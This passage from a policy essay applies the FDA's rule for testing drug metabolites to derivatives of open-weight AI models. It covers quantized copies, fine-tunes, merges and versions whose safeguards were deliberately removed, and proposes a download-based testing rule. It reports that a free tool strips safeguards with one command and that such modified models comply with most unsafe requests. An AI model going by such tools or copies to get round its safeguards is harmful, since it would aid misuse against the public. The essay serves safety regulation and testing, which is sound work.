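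Some of the people affected do work that the public wants. Tse and colleagues note that open weights let communities adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and let hospitals and other institutions keep sensitive data on their own computers. Some safety research also depends on modified models. The experiments on emergent misalignment, for example, required researchers to make models that misbehave. Unless it exempted research, a rule allowing only safe derivatives to be published could stop other scientists from checking such results.

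A rule that requires modifiers to act on known problems but not to look for them could reduce testing, because not testing would be the legally safest choice.

These objections are persuasive against requiring modifiers to repeat the original developer's whole evaluation. Tests of biological or hacking ability need experts and confidential material, and thousands of small modifiers could not run them competently. The original developer can run them once, under worst-case assumptions, for far less than it would cost everyone else.

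The objections are much weaker against a short test of refusals and accuracy. Such a test needs no secret material and takes little computing power for small models. The original developer can't run it in advance because the result depends on the particular copy. A regulator could also limit the duty to widely used derivatives. A few intermediaries account for a large share of downloads, so rules for a handful of organizations would reach many users without affecting a student who uploads a single experiment.

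Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for everyone and duties for original developers, watching how the field develops, and regulating modifiers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. In the meantime, original developers could make the modifiers' task easier by publishing their refusal tests, with the individual answers, alongside the weights. The Code of Practice already gives tools that help others reduce a model's risks as an example of a safety measure. Developers would have to keep some questions private so that nobody could train a model to pass the tests, but a volunteer who quantizes a model could run the rest before uploading the copy.

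## The metabolite rule applied to model derivatives

Even a short safety test would take too long to repeat on every modified model, so testers need a way to choose which ones to test. The FDA's rule for metabolites amounts to four questions. Can the company foresee that people's bodies will make the compound? How much of it are patients exposed to? Did the animal studies of the parent drug already cover it? If not, what would a direct test require? Testers can ask the same questions about a derivative of an AI model, but exposure is much harder to measure because they have no equivalent of a blood sample.

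### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face held 2.96 million public models in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's mid-year report. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most common starting point, with 151,448 derivatives. Google's models have 82,506, and people added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year, according to Constellation Research, which quotes the same report. If each derivative took an hour to check, checking the new Qwen derivatives alone would take about 25 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

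These totals are uncertain. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. The company may count models on other websites or define a derivative more broadly. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds derivatives by a Hugging Face tag that names the parent model, so it misses any derivative whose maker left the tag out.

About 86 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads in total. About 44,000 models, or 1.5 per cent, account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads.

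Hugging Face has no single label for quantized models, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) identified them by searching names and tags for terms such as "4bit" and "gguf". (GGUF is llama.cpp's file format, and most GGUF files hold quantized models.) Longpre and colleagues got a better estimate of their use by paying people to check the details of the most popular models by hand. Quantized models made up 12.2 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8 per cent in 2024. The share is probably higher among chat models, since the sample includes many small search and image-recognition models, which people have less reason to compress. It may also have grown since then, as the number of models listed in GGUF format rose more than fivefold in seven months of 2026, although more models need not mean more downloads.

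The original developers make very few of these copies. Of 28,531 GGUF versions of Qwen models, Qwen published 54. *Darwin Family* (2026) gives download figures for one family of merged models up to April 22, 2026. The official versions had about 33,000 downloads, copies from an account called bartowski had about 45,700, and copies from other accounts had about 17,900. Testing only the official versions would have covered about a third of the downloads.

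### Versions without safeguards

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is the newest count of models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. It found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face dating from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies of them and 547 merges. Together they equal about 0.4 per cent of the public models on the site in August. The numbers are approximate because an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy.

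Removing safeguards has become much easier. Heretic, a free tool released in late 2025, does it with a single typed command. People published about 89 new models without safeguards a month before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

10a Labs gives no download figures. The best available ones are older and come from Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which found 8,608 models with a combined 43.1 million downloads up to September 9, 2025. That is only slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Download figures were missing for 837 of the models. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of the 8,608 may have kept their safeguards.

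Sokhansanj estimated that quantized copies made up 47.5 per cent of these models but only 10.1 per cent of their downloads. The second figure looks too low, because one account that specializes in compressed copies, mradermacher, had 21.5 per cent of the downloads. Sokhansanj left out models with ambiguous labels when estimating the quantized share, which may explain the mismatch.

### What a download measures

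The FDA measures exposure in the blood. A download count is more like a count of pharmacy orders, which shows roughly what people obtained but not what they took. Hugging Face counts requests to its servers for certain files, according to its *Models Download Stats*. A contributor to a forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, said that a request for a small settings file can count as a download. Users in the thread also reported that some all-time totals had fallen.

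The public figures include repeat downloads by the same user, as Hugging Face acknowledges, and many downloads are automated. The small text-search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, or over 7 million times a day, probably mostly by automated systems that fetch it each time they start. In a clearer example from Longpre and colleagues, the program vLLM downloads the model OPT-125M whenever its developers run their routine checks, though hardly anyone uses OPT-125M for anything else. Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal records, so they could count at most one download per user per day, a correction outsiders can't make.

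Download counts also miss a lot of use. A company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. People can get models elsewhere, for example through Ollama, a service for downloading and running models on personal computers. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use models without safeguards. Of these, 43 per cent mention Ollama in their instructions and 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

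Quantization also makes download counts harder to interpret, because Hugging Face counts downloads for a whole repository (the folder that holds a model's files), and one repository can contain the same model at several levels of compression. The public count then doesn't show how many people chose the 4-bit file and how many the 2-bit file, and the two may refuse different requests.

The amount of text a model processes would be a closer measure of exposure. *The ATOM Report* uses such figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Longpre and colleagues considered the same source but rejected it because OpenRouter has a limited set of users and its figures favor models that are hard to reach in other ways. A regulator could ask the large hosting companies for their records, but these would leave out models people run on their own computers.

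### A family with a million downloads

Suppose download counts were accurate, and an invented family of models had 1,000,000 downloads in a month.

| Version | Monthly downloads | Share (%) | Above 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400,000 | 40 | Already tested |
| Developer's 4-bit version | 300,000 | 30 | Yes |
| Community 4-bit version | 200,000 | 20 | Yes |
| Medical fine-tune | 60,000 | 6 | No |
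| Merge | 30,000 | 3 | No |
| Version without safeguards | 10,000 | 1 | No |

Under a rule like the FDA's current one, testers would examine both 4-bit versions, which is sensible because together they account for half of all downloads. The FDA's 2008 rule set the threshold at 10 per cent of the parent instead of the total. Here that would be 40,000 downloads, so the medical fine-tune would need a test too. Neither rule would require testing the merge or the version without safeguards.

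The version without safeguards may be the most dangerous of the six, depending on who uses it. Sokhansanj found that 20 modified models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8 per cent for 5 unmodified models. In the invented family, the original has 40 times as many downloads as the version without safeguards. At those rates, it would give about ten times as many unsafe answers if every download led to the same number of unsafe requests.

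The version without safeguards would therefore do more harm only if its users made unsafe requests more than ten times as often, or if their requests were much more serious. Both are plausible, since someone planning a crime has a reason to choose that version. A single successful attack with a biological weapon could outweigh all the other harm the model family causes. The download share doesn't measure how often users make unsafe requests or how serious those requests are.

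A percentage also doesn't account for the size of the family. Suppose one derivative makes up half of a second family's 2,000 monthly downloads. A 10 per cent rule would require testing that derivative, with 1,000 downloads, but not the version in the first family with 10,000. Smith and Obach's objection to treating a 1-gram and a 1-milligram dose alike applies here.

A fixed threshold would avoid this. At 5,000 downloads a month, all five derivatives in the large family would need a test and none in the small one would. But the small family might be copies of a very capable model. Models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and those with over 100 billion account for about 1 per cent. A threshold based only on downloads would mean testing mostly small models, which are the least able to help with a serious attack.

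Both kinds of threshold also depend on what counts as one version. The 200,000 downloads of the community 4-bit version might be spread across 25 uploads with 8,000 downloads each, which would put each upload below 1 per cent of the total. Chemists don't have this problem, because every molecule of a metabolite is the same, but two volunteers' 4-bit copies can have different rounding errors and so refuse different requests. A practical compromise is to add up the downloads of all copies made with the same method when deciding whether to test, then test the most popular copy.

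### The FDA's questions for each kind of derivative

| Derivative | Can the developer foresee it? | How much do people use it? | Do tests of the original cover it? | What would a direct test take? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own 4-bit copy | Yes, the developer makes it | Often a lot | Mostly for knowledge, not reliably for refusals | A few hundred prompts, plus accuracy questions | Test before release |
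| Volunteer's 4-bit copy | Yes, but not the exact settings | A lot in total, over many uploads | As above | As above | Test the most popular copies |
| Ordinary fine-tune | Yes, but not the training data | Usually little, with some exceptions | Poorly for refusals and for the new task | The same short test, plus questions about the new task | Test if use is high or mistakes are serious |
| Merge | Yes, but not the combination | 1.3% of downloads in 2025 | Poorly, even if every component has passed | As for a fine-tune | Test if use is high |
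| Distilled model | Only if the developer makes it | Often unknown | No, it has different parameters | As for a new model | Treat as a new model |
| Version without safeguards | Yes, for any popular open-weight model | Probably little | Only if the developer tested without safeguards | Expert tests of dangerous abilities | Test the worst case before release |

In one respect, model derivatives are easier to foresee than drug metabolites. A drug company's experiments with liver cells can give misleading results, but an AI developer can look at what people did to its last model. It can also make the 4-bit copies itself, using the same programs that volunteers use.

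The comparison is weakest on coverage. A rat given a drug produces metabolites, but testing a model doesn't produce its derivatives, so a developer can only argue from experiments on similar derivatives that the original model's results still apply. That argument is fairly good for dangerous knowledge, which most modifications leave largely intact, but poor for refusals, which quantization, fine-tuning, merging and distillation have each weakened in some experiments. The FDA can presume that tests of the parent drug are usually enough, but for refusals it is safer to presume that tests of the parent model are not enough.

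The low cost of direct tests partly makes up for this. To test a metabolite, a company may have to synthesize it and give it to rats for months. Sokhansanj ran all 25 models in the experiment on one rented machine with a single high-end processor, and had another AI model judge the answers. Han and Takahashi used a much broader set of 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks, covering harmful requests, cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general ability. *State of Open Models in 2026*, from the consultancy theCUBE Research, advises companies to test quantized versions separately, which is affordable for refusals and accuracy.

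A drug regulator needs a fairly high threshold partly because each additional study uses animals, money and time. A much lower threshold makes sense for a test that takes an hour. The lower threshold doesn't apply to expert tests of biological or hacking ability, which the developer can run once on the worst-case version of the model.

### Differences between metabolism and modification

The FDA's threshold assumes that low exposure usually means low risk. The comparison with metabolites fails for deliberate misuse, because some people search for the most dangerous version of a model, while enzymes produce metabolites without any such aim. One copy is enough for misuse, and an attacker can make it privately so that it never appears in a download count, so no threshold based on use could catch it. The comparison still holds for accidents, because people who compress a model to fit on a laptop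 or train it on radiology reports are not trying to make it harmful.

One company has to answer for all of a drug's metabolites because they come from its product, but a model's derivatives have many makers. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published models without safeguards and at least 1,011 that had repackaged such models, and only 24 per cent of the first group also belonged to the second. This changes who should run a test but not which versions need one. Use is more concentrated than the number of makers suggests. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 accounts had 85.8 per cent of the downloads. If the largest repackagers added a short refusal test to the programs they already use to compress models, the test would cover the versions most users download.

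The number of derivatives has no fixed limit. Toh and Jain write that it depends only on how many people can fine-tune the model. But a percentage rule keeps the number of tests small, because at most nine versions can each have more than 10 per cent of a family's downloads.

The threshold could leave half of a family's use untested if a thousand versions below it each had 0.05 per cent of the downloads. Testers could check a random sample of these versions. If they tested 60 and found weakened refusals in none, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the thousand had the problem. Because there is no limit on the number of derivatives, the rule needs this added sample, but the comparison with drug metabolites still holds.

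The rule's timing needs a similar change. A drug's metabolites are present from the first dose, but people keep making new derivatives for years after a model's release, so before release a developer can test only the ones it expects. Drug companies may also need more animal studies after a late discovery, such as a metabolite that builds up only in later trials. Similarly, a derivative could need testing once its downloads pass a certain number.

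A more serious problem is that weights cannot be recalled. A company can take a drug off the market, as happened with troglitazone, and patients soon run out of it. Deleting a model from a website is much less effective. After 10a Labs collected its data, the account Triangle104 and its 936 compressed models without safeguards disappeared from Hugging Face, but other people's copies remain in circulation. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied image models that users of the forum 4chan shared for making fake nude pictures. Nearly all the links led to one archive. Of the models there, 63 per cent had been deleted from their original site at least once, but anyone could still download them.

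Testing a model after release can still help prevent accidents. A hospital that learns its copy gets drug doses wrong will want to replace it, and the maker can publish a repaired version. But a warning won't stop someone who wants the dangerous version, and may even help that person find it. The decisive test for grave misuse therefore has to come before the developer releases the weights, although the comparison with late-discovered metabolites might suggest that later tests are enough.

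### A rule for derivatives

The following rule is an inference from the FDA's rule and the experiments on derivatives. No regulator has adopted it, and nobody has tried it out.

1. Before releasing a model's weights, the developer makes the most dangerous version it can and tests that for grave harms, such as help with biological weapons. If the result is unacceptable, it does not release the weights.
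2. The developer also makes and tests the versions it expects many people to use, such as 4-bit copies in the common formats and a few ordinary fine-tunes. These need only a short test of refusals and accuracy.
3. After release, a derivative gets the same short test once its downloads, added to those of near-identical copies, pass a fixed number. Testers also check a random sample of the less popular versions.
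4. Some derivatives need a test however few people use them. Examples are models for medical decisions, models trained on hacking or dangerous biology, and derivatives of an original that only narrowly passed its worst-case test.

Drug regulation has a precedent for basing tests on severity. The FDA can ask about metabolites in urine or bile even if their levels in the blood are low, and it looks more closely at acyl glucuronides. It wants all the data on the parent drug and the metabolite considered, not just the percentage, when deciding whether to test a metabolite directly.

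In the invented family, the developer would test its own 4-bit version before release, and the community's 4-bit version and the merge would need a test when they became popular. The medical fine-tune would need a test before anyone relied on it, and that test would include medical questions written by people who know the subject. For the version without safeguards, the main concern is how much it could help an attacker, which the developer's worst-case test should already have measured. A refusal test of that version would be pointless, since everyone knows that it doesn't refuse.

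The hardest part to settle is the number of downloads in step 3. The FDA's 10 per cent has no toxicological basis, and there is no better basis yet for a figure for models. A rough calculation can at least show what the number should depend on. A test is worth running if

n · r · h > c

where n is the number of answers people get from the derivative, r is the expected increase in the rate of harmful mistakes, h is the average cost of one such mistake, and c is the cost of the test. This assumes that the test would find the problem and that users would then switch to a better version, so it is somewhat optimistic.

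Suppose each download of the medical fine-tune leads to 10 questions a month, and fine-tuning has added one harmful mistake per thousand questions. Its 60,000 downloads then produce 600 additional mistakes a month, so a $500 test would pay for itself within a month if each mistake did more than about 83 cents of harm. For a derivative with 1,000 downloads and the same increase, each mistake would have to do more than $50 of harm. A wrong drug dose can easily do that much harm, but a factual error in a short story usually doesn't, so the download threshold should be far lower for medical models than for models people use for entertainment.
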